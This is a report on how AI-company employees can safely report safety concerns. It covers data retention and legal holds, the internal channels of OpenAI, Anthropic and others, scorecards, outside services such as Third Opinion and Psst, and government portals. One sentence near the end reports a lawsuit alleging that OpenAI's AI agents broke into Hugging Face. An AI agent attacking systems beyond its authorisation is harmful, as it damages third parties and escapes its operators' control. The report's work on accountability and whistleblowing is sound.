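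The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, similarly lets the employer keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose of processing it requires. A report without a name can still be personal data if someone could reasonably work out who wrote it. The evaluator can ask the employer to erase the data, and the receipt could support the request without revealing a name. The employer can refuse if EU or national law requires it to keep the data, or if it needs the data to bring or defend a legal claim.

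The launch lead also has rights over the same file because it contains personal data about them. If the investigation clears them, they have a strong case for having their name removed. The company could then keep the finding that someone mistakenly marked the test as complete, replacing the name with a job title, or leaving out the title too if only one person held that job.

### Legal holds in the United States

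SB 53's rules on the anonymous reporting process set no retention period. American law mostly matters once a company expects a dispute. From then on, the company is under a legal hold, and an automatic deletion timer left running can destroy evidence.

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal conduct through a confidential portal. An article on Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' briefings, warns that an AI company may have to start a legal hold if it reasonably expects an investigation by her office.

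Federal court rules let a judge act against a party that lost electronic records because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them for litigation, if the records can't be restored or replaced. The harshest measures, such as telling the jury to assume that the records were unfavourable, require a finding that the party meant to deprive its opponent of them. Deletion is easy to defend if it was done by a timer that applied equally to every case before anyone expected a lawsuit, but much harder if the recipient deleted only the evaluator's report.

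A 2002 federal law makes it a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, to knowingly destroy a record with intent to obstruct a federal investigation, including one that is expected but has not yet begun. Congress passed it after Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, shredded documents as an official inquiry approached. In 2005 the Supreme Court overturned the firm's conviction, which was under a different obstruction law, because the jury instructions had not required proof that the firm knew it was doing wrong. The court accepted that retention policies are common and that managers may ordinarily tell staff to follow them. A company therefore needs a lawful deletion routine in place before it expects an investigation, and has to suspend the routine once it expects one.

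Legal holds make scheduled deletion less reliable for the most serious reports. A complaint about expenses will usually be deleted on schedule. But if an evaluator reports that the company launched a model without a promised safety test, the company's lawyers may expect an investigation as soon as they read the report. They could then keep the conversation for years, and the evaluator would lose the protection that scheduled deletion seemed to offer. The company should explain this in its policy before anyone submits a report.

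During a hold, the company can restrict access to the conversation by moving an encrypted copy to separate storage, splitting the key between outside counsel and an outside director, and removing the recipients' access. The portal should tell the evaluator about the hold, if the law permits, and replace the deletion date with a notice. GlobaLeaks' 180-day limit on postponing deletion could be too short, because a lawsuit may last far longer. An administrator might then have to lengthen the channel's retention period, which would affect new reports too.

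The evaluator may also have a duty to preserve evidence. Someone planning to sue for retaliation should ask a lawyer before deleting replies or destroying notes, even though SecureDrop sources have good security reasons to delete each reply after reading it.

### Keeping a case record without the conversation

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, considers five to seven years a typical time to keep reports and investigations. It uses this standard to score AI companies' whistleblowing policies, and none of the eight it assessed earned a point on it. Five to seven years is about 87 to 122 times as long as Third Opinion's 21 days.

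The periods differ so much partly because the two kinds of service keep data for different purposes. Third Opinion tells users to leave out confidential details, and the user decides what to do with the experts' answers, so it has little to prove later. A company has to show what it learned and how it responded, possibly years after the launch. In California, an employee generally has three years to sue under the state's main whistleblower statute, so a company that deleted everything after 60 days could leave both sides without evidence.

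A split design applies a short period to the conversation and a long one to a minimal record of the case. For the evaluator's report, it could work as follows:

| Data | Period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and files from the evaluator | 60 days after closure | Wording and metadata could identify the author |
| Receipt, report keys and visit dates | 60 days after closure | Nobody needs them once the messages are gone |
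| Case number and the dates of receipt and closure | Five years | They show when the company learned of the problem |
| The allegation, in neutral words | Five years | It shows what the company learned |
| The checklist and test records | Five years | They prove the breach without the evaluator's help |
| The finding, the decision and who made it | Five years | They show how the company responded |
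| An entry recording the deletion | Five years | It shows that the deletion was routine |

A Swedish employer would have to shorten the long period or remove all personal data from the record. Some systems already include the last entry. *Permissions of the recipients*, a guide to the reporting channel provided by the Catalan public body AOC, explains that the log records who deleted a complaint.

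SpeakUp comes closest to the whole design. By default, it deletes the messages and the reporter's documents when the chosen period ends, and the company decides which other fields to keep. It can also use AI to remove sensitive passages from a field, but it warns that this may miss some. A field the company keeps could therefore still contain the evaluator's words if recipients pasted them from the report. In GlobaLeaks, a recipient can permanently redact parts of a report, but the rest is all deleted on the same date, so the long-term record would have to be kept in another system.

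The design depends on a fair summary. "Concern about documentation of a test" describes the evaluator's report too mildly to be much use as proof of a warning. The compliance officer should post the proposed wording in the channel before closing the case so the evaluator can correct it. Most anonymous reporters never return, so the outside director should also compare the summary with the original before the timer deletes it.

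The evaluator also needs a way to prove they wrote the report once the receipt is gone. When the case closes, the portal could issue a long random phrase that gives no access to anything, and keep only its hash in the case record. If the evaluator later sued, they could reveal the phrase, and the court could check that it produced the same hash. The company should also give the evaluator a digitally signed copy of the summary and the hash, so that the proof doesn't depend on the company preserving its own record. A colleague who found the phrase or the signed copy could still identify the evaluator, so the evaluator should keep both with a lawyer.

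The split design works well for a missing test because the company's own files prove the allegation. It works less well for the launch lead's remark that the results were fine. If nobody took minutes and the others at the meeting say they don't remember, the evaluator's message may be the only record from the time. Before the deletion date, the compliance officer should explain this and ask whether the evaluator wants the company to keep the message longer or would rather give a lawyer a signed statement and have the message deleted.

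## What the AI companies' channels provide

The number of these safeguards the evaluator gets depends on the employer. OpenAI publishes its general policy on raising concerns. Anthropic's published policy covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have described parts of their channels in codes of conduct, public statements or answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute.

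| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published policy | In full | Only for breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | Code of conduct | Code of conduct and harassment policy | None |
| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes, inside the hotline tool | Yes | Planned for AI risks | Yes |
| Anonymous two-way messages | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Operator of the tool | EQS Group | NAVEX | Not public | EQS Group | Not public |
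| Who receives reports | Compliance | Responsible Scaling Officer | Unclear | For AI risks, a governance team and two executives (planned) | Legal, HR or a manager |
| Deadlines | Acknowledgement in 2 business days and an update by day 30, for misconduct | None public | 7, 30 and 90 days | None public | None |
| Deletion rule | None public | None public | None public | None public | None public |

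The entries on anonymity and deadlines for Google DeepMind and xAI come from the companies' own survey answers in late 2025, which outsiders can't check against the internal policies. The entry naming EQS Group as Meta's vendor is inferred from the web address of Meta's portal, which uses the same vendor domain as OpenAI's.

### OpenAI's two procedures

Under its policy of 12 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) handles misconduct reports differently from AI safety concerns. For misconduct, it aims to acknowledge a report within two business days. After checking for conflicts of interest, it assigns the case to a team, typically from Compliance, Employee Relations or Security. The investigator collects documents, interviews people, and takes the findings to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome and any discipline. The reporter gets an update within 30 days of the report unless there are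 extenuating circumstances. For some concerns, including retaliation, OpenAI may also check on the reporter 30 to 45 days after closing the case.

OpenAI reviews AI safety concerns in a process it distinguishes from a formal investigation. Compliance staff and subject experts check whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision with enough information. They can find no problem with the decision process, or take the concern to senior leadership, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The two-day and 30-day deadlines appear only in the misconduct procedure. For a safety concern, OpenAI promises to follow up and tell the reporter when the review has ended, but sets no deadline.

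The evaluator's report could fall under either procedure. OpenAI lists failure to follow its published safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, as an example of a safety concern. But it counts an *intentional* breach of its AI safety policies, or any breach of AI law, as misconduct. The evaluator knows the folder is empty, but not whether anyone skipped the test on purpose. If the framework promised the test, skipping it also breaks SB 53, so the evaluator could cite that law in the report and ask for an investigation.

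The choice between a review and an investigation matters most if executives knew that the test was incomplete. If they approved the launch believing that the test was complete, the review should catch that they lacked information. If they knew it was incomplete and launched anyway, reviewers could decide that the right people made an informed decision and close the case, whereas an investigator would have to decide whether the launch broke a rule.

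Employees and contractors can use the Integrity Line, although OpenAI asks contractors to go to their own employer first unless the matter is an emergency or involves OpenAI employees. People who receive a report can use the line to ask an anonymous reporter for more information or a meeting, and the reporter can refuse. Anonymity has at least one exception, in South Korea, where OpenAI may need to confirm the identity of someone who reports workplace or sexual harassment.

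OpenAI promises more confidentiality to staff who give their names in the European Union than elsewhere. It limits what any reporter tells it to people with a strict need to know. In the European Union, it also promises not to share the reporter's identity, or details that could reveal it, beyond authorised staff without explicit consent. If an investigator told the launch lead who had complained, an evaluator in Dublin could object on the basis of that promise, while one in San Francisco would have to argue about whether the launch lead needed to know.

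In December 2025, Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised OpenAI for running its whistleblowing channels through the legal team that would also have to defend the company. OpenAI's January policy puts Compliance in charge, but Security can still lead an investigation, so a report could reach the staff who reportedly use ChatGPT to trace leaks. OpenAI promises to respect requests for anonymity, but the policy does not expressly forbid investigators from searching access logs to identify the whistleblower.

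### AIWI's assessment of OpenAI's policy

AIWI had reviewed OpenAI's previous policy, a three-page document from 2024, and sent the company 13 recommendations. In January 2026 AIWI judged that the new 13-page version addressed eight of them significantly or partly, including three of the five it considered critical: a central role for Compliance, a separate category for AI safety concerns, and deadlines. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived, so the count doesn't show how much influence they had.

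AIWI considers the policy the most comprehensive that any frontier AI company has published. It also found four SB 53 requirements, as it reads the law, to which OpenAI does not explicitly commit:

- monthly updates to the reporter during an investigation
- quarterly reports to officers and directors
- an annual notice to staff about their rights under the law
- a separate process when a report accuses senior leaders

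OpenAI may do all of this in practice, as AIWI acknowledges, and its legal duties don't depend on its policy. But the omissions still affect reporters. In a four-month investigation, SB 53 would require about four updates, while OpenAI's policy provides for one by day 30 and a message at the end. An anonymous evaluator who doesn't know that another update is due on day 60 has less reason to log in again and may miss a question the investigator has posted.

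AIWI also found no way to appeal, no details showing that Compliance is independent of executives, and no published measures of how well the channel works. It praised OpenAI for opening the anonymous line to all staff, not just the safety employees whom SB 53 covers.

AIWI and the Future of Life Institute disagree about whether OpenAI has a separate process for complaints about executives. AIWI found none, but the Institute gave OpenAI ten out of ten for having a separate channel. OpenAI's policy supports AIWI's reading. It includes a check for conflicts of interest and allows OpenAI to notify the board's audit committee of serious allegations, but it does not list the board among the ways to raise a concern. The Institute may have relied on OpenAI's survey answers, which name board members among the possible recipients. An employee who had read only the policy would not know that they could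 report to board members.

### Anthropic's policy on breaches of its safety rules

Anthropic first published its noncompliance policy in December 2025. According to AIWI, reports went to Jared Kaplan, then the Responsible Scaling Officer, and reports about him went to the company's president. Anthropic released a revised version to staff in February 2026 and posted it publicly on 24 March. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the company said the revision added reporting channels and a way to ask informally about a possible breach.

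The revised policy guarantees anonymity only inside the vendor's hotline tool. It describes email as the "simplest" route, and Anthropic plans to add a workflow in Slack, its workplace messaging system. Email from a work account identifies its sender, so an evaluator who uses it gets confidentiality at best. A Slack message would also identify its sender unless Anthropic built the workflow to hide the name.

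The informal route carries a similar risk. Suppose the evaluator asks by email whether a missing test would count as a breach, then reports a missing test through the hotline a week later. Even if the hotline hides their name, the recipient can connect the report to the email. Anthropic could avoid this by accepting informal questions through the hotline and recommending that anyone who might later want to be anonymous ask there.

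The evaluator's concern, a missing cyberattack test, may fall outside Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, as updated in July 2026, describes an anonymous channel specifically for violations of commitments under that policy. The policy's capability thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic assesses cyberattacks under a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it also uses to comply with SB 53. The missing test would therefore more naturally be a breach of that framework.

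Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that it has another whistleblowing policy, which broadly covers breaches of law, company policies and its own standards. That policy would presumably cover the missing test. But it is internal, so outsiders can't tell whether it promises the same anonymity, who receives the reports or how quickly they reply. Publishing it would fill the largest gap in what is known about Anthropic's channel.

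When a company weakens its commitments, a channel for reporting breaches of them covers less. The Institute criticised version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy for retreating from earlier promises to pause development. An employee who thinks Anthropic should pause can still raise the concern, but can no longer report a failure to pause as a breach of the withdrawn promise. The rules also change often. The noncompliance policy matches version 3.0, while Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July. Someone reporting a breach should therefore name the version that applied at the time.

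Anthropic's strongest commitments concern checking its whistleblowing system. Its policy provides for tests of the hotline and quarterly updates to the board. AIWI called Anthropic the first frontier AI company to commit publicly to monitoring its whistleblowing system and reviewing it internally and externally, but said it had no details of what the company would measure or how. Anthropic had earlier given some informal figures on the channel's use during a review with METR, which evaluates AI models, but it has not committed to publishing such figures regularly.

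### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and other developers

Google's code of conduct tells employees and contractors where to raise concerns and forbids retaliation. In the late-2025 survey, Google DeepMind said its policy allows anonymous reports with technical protection, such as a hotline or an encrypted system. It also appears to have chosen the strongest option on timing: acknowledgement within 7 days, an update within 30 and an outcome within 90, with a right to go to the company's leadership or a regulator if the company misses a deadline. These terms would be better than OpenAI's, but staff can rely on them only if the internal policy contains them, which the public can't check.

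Meta has a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy for staff but publishes only a summary of it, in its code of conduct. By June 2026 it was also writing a procedure for reporting AI risks, according to the Future of Life Institute. Employees could use it to report breaches of Meta's safety framework or a catastrophic danger, anonymously if they chose. The reports would ultimately go to an internal governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. In its description to the Institute, Meta did not explain how it would keep a report from either executive if the report accused them.

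Meta's treatment of a former employee may also discourage staff from reporting concerns. The company obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that stops Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company. She faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. The Institute considers Meta's policy reasonable as written but thinks this kind of enforcement undermines it. An evaluator deciding whether to trust Meta could reasonably take the dispute into account, although it is about a book and doesn't show how Meta would treat an internal safety report.

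xAI publishes no policy. In its survey answers, it said that staff can report anonymously but that its policy specifies no technical measures to protect their identity. The policy explicitly covers only breaches of law, and xAI sets no deadlines. An xAI evaluator would therefore have to show that the missing test might be illegal, and could not count on a reply by any particular date.

Even less information is public about companies other than these five. Mistral, a French developer, states that it has a formal whistleblower policy and an anonymous channel, but the Institute could not find the policy. If Mistral has at least 50 workers, the EU's Whistleblower Directive requires it to run an internal channel. Alibaba's code of ethics directs employees to a compliance officer and forbids retaliation. In 2021, however, the company ignored an employee's internal complaint, then dismissed her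 after she publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault. The Institute found no public policy from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai.

### The Future of Life Institute's scores

The Institute scores whistleblowing policies on 29 items, each from 0 to 10. It took most of the items from ISO 37002, the EU Directive and guidelines from the International Chamber of Commerce, and added some about AI. Its staff score the policies using public documents and the companies' survey answers, and give 0 where they have no information. A 0 can therefore mean either that a company lacks a safeguard or that it has not disclosed it. A separate panel of seven experts grades each company's governance as a whole.

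In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta 10 out of 10 for anonymous two-way reporting, and gave xAI 5. All eight companies it assessed got 0 for a policy on keeping and deleting data. The Summer 2026 edition of its assessment, which uses evidence up to 3 June, added Mistral. Every company again got 0 for that policy, but the scores for two-way reporting changed sharply.

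| Score out of 10 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous two-way reporting, late 2025 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 | – |
| Anonymous two-way reporting, summer 2026 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Retention and deletion policy, both editions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (2026 only) |
| Average for the whole policy, late 2025 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 | – |
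| Average for the whole policy, summer 2026 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

OpenAI's 0 in 2026 is almost certainly a mistake. The Institute lists OpenAI's January policy as its source, but that policy describes an anonymous line through which Compliance can communicate with the reporter "while maintaining your anonymity". The Institute doesn't explain the change.

In 2026 Google answered that nothing in its whistleblowing policy had changed since the previous year and skipped the rest of that part of the survey, yet 11 of its 29 scores changed. Its score for two-way reporting fell from 10 to 0, while confidentiality rose from 2 to 8 and protection for people who handle reports rose from 0 to 8. Unless Google's public documents changed substantially, these differences come from changes in the marking between editions. A change of a few points at another company is therefore weak evidence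 that its channel got better or worse.

The disputed scores have little effect on the overall averages. The Institute appears to average the points within each of five categories and then average the categories. Two-way reporting is one of eight points in its category, so raising its score from 0 to 10 would add 10 ÷ 8 ÷ 5 = 0.25 to a company's overall average. That would lift OpenAI from 5.4 to about 5.6 and Google from 5.6 to about 5.9, ahead of Anthropic. The differences among these three companies are too small to guide an employee's choice.

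Meta's average rose from 2.2 to 4.7, although its main policy stayed private. Meta took part in the survey in 2026 but not in 2025, so at least some of the rise probably reflects new disclosures rather than changes at the company.

The zeros for deletion show that the Institute found no retention policy, but a company may still have one. None of the survey's 16 questions about whistleblowing covers how long a company keeps reports or how it deletes them, so a company with a private policy could earn points only by volunteering the information. OpenAI's policy does lack a retention period, although the company promises in it to handle personal data in EU reports according to the GDPR.

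A deletion rule that the evaluator can't read is little better to them than no rule. A company could remove the uncertainty by publishing one paragraph that states how long it keeps data, what event starts that period and how it treats backups.

### The campaign to publish policies

In July 2025, AIWI launched a campaign with more than 35 signatories to persuade AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. AIWI's *AI Companies* defines three levels of transparency. A company at Level 0 discloses little more than that a policy exists. At Level 1, it publishes the policy, including who investigates reports, the deadlines for doing so, and how a whistleblower can appeal. At Level 2, it also publishes evidence of how the system works in practice. By December 2025, AIWI considered OpenAI's policy public and Anthropic's only partly public, and no frontier AI company had reached Level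 2.

Publishing a whistleblowing policy helps protect reporters because staff can read it at home. Opening it on the company intranet may leave a record that could help identify a reporter. One former insider told AIWI that managers automatically learned when an employee took training on internal whistleblowing. An employee in AIWI's anonymous survey said they felt uncomfortable asking how the procedures worked.

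A published policy also lets a lawyer advise the evaluator before they approach the company, and lets outsiders find omissions such as the missing deadlines for safety concerns. AIWI argues that companies lose nothing by publishing their policies, since these contain no trade secrets. That is true of the parts that state who receives reports and when they reply. Details of the logging configuration might help an attacker, but a company can give those to an auditor instead of publishing them.

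The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. In September 2025, Anthropic nevertheless endorsed SB 53, which contains such protections.

### What an employee can check

An employee can test some of a company's promises from a personal device. They can check whether the portal opens without a login, works in Tor Browser, and lets them return to a report later. The browser's developer tools show whether the page contacts other companies' servers or stores cookies. The employee can also submit a harmless question, such as which version of the policy applies, and see whether a reply arrives on time.

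These checks reveal bad designs more reliably than they confirm good ones. A portal that requires a staff login is not anonymous, but one that requires no identifying information may still record IP addresses. A quick answer to a harmless question also doesn't show how recipients would treat an accusation against an executive.

| Promise | What the employee can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
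| Anonymous submission | Whether the portal asks for a name or login | Connection logs at the vendor |
| No access to metadata | Which servers the browser contacts | What the vendor can give the company |
| Need-to-know access | Any roles that the policy names | Who has opened or exported the report |
| A reply by a certain date | Whether the reply arrives | How recipients treat other reports |
| Deletion | Whether the receipt stops working | Backups, exports and copies of keys |

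Employees can't verify OpenAI's promise that it has "no way to access the metadata", but an auditor could. The auditor could submit a report from a known IP address, then log in with OpenAI's most powerful administrator account and search for the address. OpenAI could then ask the vendor's support staff for it. If both attempts failed, and the contract forbade the vendor to provide such data, the claim would be well supported, though only for the vendor's portal.

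### Evidence that companies could publish

Four kinds of evidence would help with what employees can't see, and they answer different questions.

**Architecture documents** would describe where the service creates and stores keys, what it logs, who can add a recipient, and when each copy of a report is deleted. GlobaLeaks publishes this information about its software, which is why outsiders have been able to find problems such as the shared salt. A company would also have to describe its own settings, because the same product can run with or without key escrow. These documents show how the channel should work, so an auditor can compare them with the real system.

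**Outside audits** can show whether the system matched its description on the day of the audit. The scope of an audit matters more than its existence, because a vendor's security certificate may cover its data centre but not a customer's choice of who receives reports. An audit of an employer-run channel should include abuse by legitimate administrators, which Ongaro and Fiorillo left out of their review of GlobaLeaks. The company should publish the audit's scope, the unresolved faults and the date of the next audit.

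Test reports would show how recipients handle a concern. With the board's permission, an outside tester could submit invented concerns and record how long the recipients took to reply, whom they told, and whether an accused executive found out. Another group could use the company's logs to try to identify who submitted the concerns. Anthropic's planned hotline tests could provide such evidence if they check more than whether the line works and if the company publishes the results.

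A small test can't prove much about anonymity. If investigators had a 14% chance of tracing each test report, they would still fail to trace any of 20 reports in about 5% of such tests. Ruling out a 1% chance with the same confidence would take about 300 reports without a successful trace. A single successful trace reveals a flaw, so the most valuable part of a write-up of the test is the description of what went wrong.

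**Usage statistics** would show whether staff use the channel and what happens after they report. AIWI suggests publishing the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, the outcomes, retaliation complaints, and how many reporters later left the company. It also suggests staff surveys, which include people who never reported anything. The Future of Life Institute suggests that at least 70% of staff should agree in such surveys that they can raise safety concerns without fear.

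Such figures are already common in other industries. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases. The Institute names Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens as companies that publish them every year.

The number of reports can be hard to interpret, because a company with none may have no problems, or staff who don't trust the channel. AIWI cites a George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American companies, which linked more reports to fewer and smaller fines and lawsuits. A high share of anonymous reports could mean that staff trust the tool or that they fear their managers. Asking people in a survey why they stayed anonymous would help to tell which explanation is right.

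AI companies also have far fewer employees than most companies that publish these figures, so detailed statistics could expose a reporter. If a company announced that it had received one anonymous report about safety testing in the second quarter and had confirmed it, everyone on the evaluator's team would know which report it meant. The company could instead publish annual totals in broad categories, combine several years when the numbers are small, and give the full figures to an outside auditor.

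## Channels run outside the company

An evaluator who can't check the company's promises may prefer a channel the company doesn't run. When GIJN tried the digital safe that the non-profit Psst offers tech workers, it found that Psst advises them to consider avoiding HR hotlines.

An outside channel removes the threats that come from the company controlling the system. No company administrator can read the report, no executive can close the case early, and the company's lawyers don't receive it. The work laptop and the document system still keep their records, though, and if the outside recipient asks the company about a missing cyberattack test, the manager can work out who would have noticed.

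An outsider, unlike a compliance officer, can't open the launch checklist, so the evaluator may have to reveal or copy confidential material to make the allegation credible. Most outsiders also can't make the company run the test.

### How Third Opinion works

AIWI built Third Opinion for people who don't yet know whether their concern is serious. The user asks experts a general question and doesn't accuse anyone. AIWI describes a process that would work as follows for the evaluator:

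1. The evaluator writes a question that contains no confidential information and doesn't identify the company.
2. The evaluator submits it over Tor to a GlobaLeaks site that AIWI runs on its own servers in Germany, and receives credentials for logging back in.
3. AIWI's staff help to refine the question, usually on a call over anonymous calling software.
4. The evaluator and AIWI choose experts with no meaningful ties to the evaluator's company.
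5. Each expert accepts confidentiality terms before receiving the question.
6. AIWI posts the experts' answers on the site and relays any follow-up questions.
7. The evaluator decides what to do next, and AIWI deletes the conversation after 21 days of inactivity.

In AIWI's example, a fictional employee, Tom, first asks, "Should my lab publish their model evals?" After the call, the question covers which factors should determine whether a lab publishes its evaluations, when it should withhold them, and what other labs have done. The new wording gives the experts more specific points to address and no longer implies that Tom's lab keeps its results private.

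An evaluator could ask an expert how worrying it would be if a developer had no results on file for a test that its launch process requires. The expert could explain how developers normally record such tests, which innocent explanations are common and what evidence would rule them out. The evaluator might then check whether the results were filed elsewhere before accusing anyone.

But the expert can't tell whether this test took place, because they haven't seen the checklist or the folder. A general question may also leave out a detail that would change the answer, such as the model already being on sale. AIWI doesn't guarantee that it will find an expert or that the expert will be right. Comparisons with other labs use only public information.

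The call puts anonymity at risk. AIWI tells users to keep their camera off and not to give their real name, but its staff still hear the user's voice and might recognize it, because AI safety is a small field. The evaluator might prefer to ask for written messages instead.

Choosing experts can also reveal the evaluator's identity. Tom suggests two researchers whose work he knows, but if the evaluator suggested a former colleague, that person might recognise the concern and guess who had asked. By default AIWI doesn't tell users who the experts are, but users can refuse to have their question sent to anyone whose identity they don't know. Experts may draw on a question in their own research, as long as they don't reveal that it came through Third Opinion.

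AIWI advertises the tool as end-to-end encrypted, but it runs on GlobaLeaks, so the evaluator still has to trust AIWI's server. Omitting confidential information from the question limits the damage if the server proves untrustworthy.

### Psst's safe and its matching system

Psst lets users deposit information in its encrypted safe and wait for a colleague to report something similar, get free advice, or ask for an introduction to a journalist. According to GIJN, Psst received about 100 requests for support in its first year, including submissions from 55 employees to a test version of the safe. Most people wanted to speak to a lawyer right away. At that stage, the service was available only in English and only to people in the tech industry and government, and users could not yet store information and decide later what to do with it.

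The matching system addresses what GIJN calls the "first-mover" problem, in which several people know about something but each waits for someone else to speak up. Psst had found at least one match by the time GIJN wrote about Psst. Matches will be rare unless many people use the safe. If five of the evaluator's colleagues could also have noticed the missing test, and each has an independent 5% chance of depositing a report, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 23%. At 20% each, it rises to 67%.

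Psst loosely modelled the safe on Callisto Vault, a tool that matches college students' reports of sexual assault. Callisto compares unique identifiers of the accused, so it finds a match when two victims name the same person. A missing test has no such identifier. One evaluator might write that nobody ran the cyberattack test, and another that the launch lead approved a launch without results. A person or a program probably has to read both reports to recognise that they describe the same event, so the evaluator should ask who can read the safe's contents before anyone finds a match.

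A match is also weaker evidence than it seems, because two people who looked in the same empty folder may both have missed the second one. A manager could deposit a fake report to find out whether anyone else had complained. Psst's lawyers can prevent this by checking who each depositor is and getting consent from both before telling either about the other. Because the model is already on sale, waiting months for a match could leave the public exposed to the danger.

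### What legal privilege adds

Encryption keeps a conversation from people who don't have the key, while attorney–client privilege lets the client keep it from a court. If an evaluator asks their own lawyer for legal advice in confidence, both can normally refuse to disclose what they said, and only the evaluator can waive that right.

If the company sued the evaluator for breach of contract and subpoenaed both AIWI and the evaluator's lawyer, AIWI might have to hand over any conversation it hadn't yet deleted, while the lawyer could object that the messages were privileged. AIWI therefore keeps confidential details out of Third Opinion and refers users who need to discuss them to organisations whose conversations with clients are privileged. It may later introduce the experts to those organisations. Privilege can cover an expert who helps a lawyer give advice, but it probably won't cover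 answers the same expert had already given through Third Opinion.

Privilege covers the evaluator's conversation with a lawyer but not the underlying facts, so a court can still ask the evaluator what was in the folder. Giving a copied checklist to a lawyer doesn't make the checklist privileged. American courts also generally don't treat a client's name as privileged, so a lawyer who knows the evaluator's name may not always be able to keep it secret. Privilege also doesn't stop someone from hacking the lawyer's email, so the evaluator needs encryption too.

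Psst tries to involve a lawyer from the start. One of its early users was Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, who sued Meta, alleging that it had ignored serious security flaws. Psst formed an attorney–client relationship with him and helped him find an employment lawyer at no cost to him. He sued under his own name, so his case doesn't show how well the safe protects an anonymous user.

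### Government channels

Regulators can't see everything inside a company, but they can make up for much of this by demanding records. If the evaluator tells a regulator where the checklist is, the regulator may be able to order the company to hand it over.

The European AI Office, which enforces parts of the EU's AI Act, launched a reporting tool in November 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page describes a secure inbox where reporters can attach documents, track their report and answer questions while staying anonymous. Contractors and shareholders can use it as well as employees, according to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026). The tool accepts reports about breaches of the AI Act by providers of general-purpose AI models and certain AI systems, so the evaluator would need to explain which duty the missing test breached.

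California's attorney general takes reports by phone, post and online form, and refers calls to the appropriate agency, according to *How to Blow the Whistle on Waste, Fraud and Illegal Activities*, a guide from the public-sector union SEIU 721. An evaluator could send an unsigned letter, but then the office couldn't ask which test was missing. SB 53 protects some reports to the attorney general but sets no anonymity or confidentiality requirements for this route, according to the Institute for Law & AI. It does exempt covered employees' reports from public-records requests (California Legislature, *CA SB53*).

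The California State Auditor's 2026–27 notice invites calls to the attorney general about possible violations of laws, regulations or certain corporate duties. It doesn't mention catastrophic risks that break no law, although SB 53 also protects covered employees who report those. Someone who reads only the notice might wrongly conclude that the attorney general's office doesn't want reports of such risks.

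California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a July attack in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that the complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little beyond public information. The attorney general's office therefore has good reason to value an account from OpenAI staff. But OpenAI can ask the court for evidence the office holds, and although governments can often withhold an informant's name, a judge may sometimes order them to reveal it.

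New York's portal comes closest to the two-way anonymous channels described earlier. When it opened in 2019, it required Tor, gave each reporter a unique code and let them exchange messages with the attorney general's office, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2019). *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity* (Gurrieri, 2026) reports that on 17 September 2026 Attorney General Letitia James urged AI workers to use the portal. The invitation covers conduct "that may put New Yorkers at risk", so it could apply to a model developed in California and sold in New York.

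Judging a report about a skipped safety test takes technical knowledge. In November James announced a unit to enforce the state's AI safety laws and provide technical expertise to other investigations, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). Until the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, the office has to rely on other laws. Mondaq lists a state data-security law and the federal law against hacking, but neither obviously covers a skipped test.

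Neither the European Commission's page nor the guides to the California and New York channels give a retention period. Government offices usually keep records on fixed schedules, and a report that starts an investigation becomes part of its file. The evaluator should therefore assume that the text will be kept for years and leave out identifying details.

### Confidentiality agreements and protected recipients

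AI companies generally require staff to keep technical and commercial information secret. SB 53 bars contracts that prevent employees from making the disclosures it protects, according to Mondaq's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*. A confidentiality agreement may still bind an employee who gives the same information to someone the law doesn't list.

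The evaluator's protection therefore depends on who receives the report as well as what it alleges. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* finds it unclear whether SB 53 covers a report to a member of Congress, or whether "Attorney General" means the state's or the federal one. The second uncertainty probably matters little, because the Institute for Law & AI reads the term as the state's attorney general, and the federal one is a federal authority anyway. Under SB 53 and California's general whistleblower statute, outside reports have roughly this protection:

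| Recipient | Catastrophic danger, reported by a covered employee | Breach of law, reported by any employee |
|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general | Yes | Yes |
| Federal agency | Yes | Yes |
| Member of Congress | Unclear | Unclear |
| New York's attorney general | Probably not | Probably |
| European AI Office | Probably not | Unclear |
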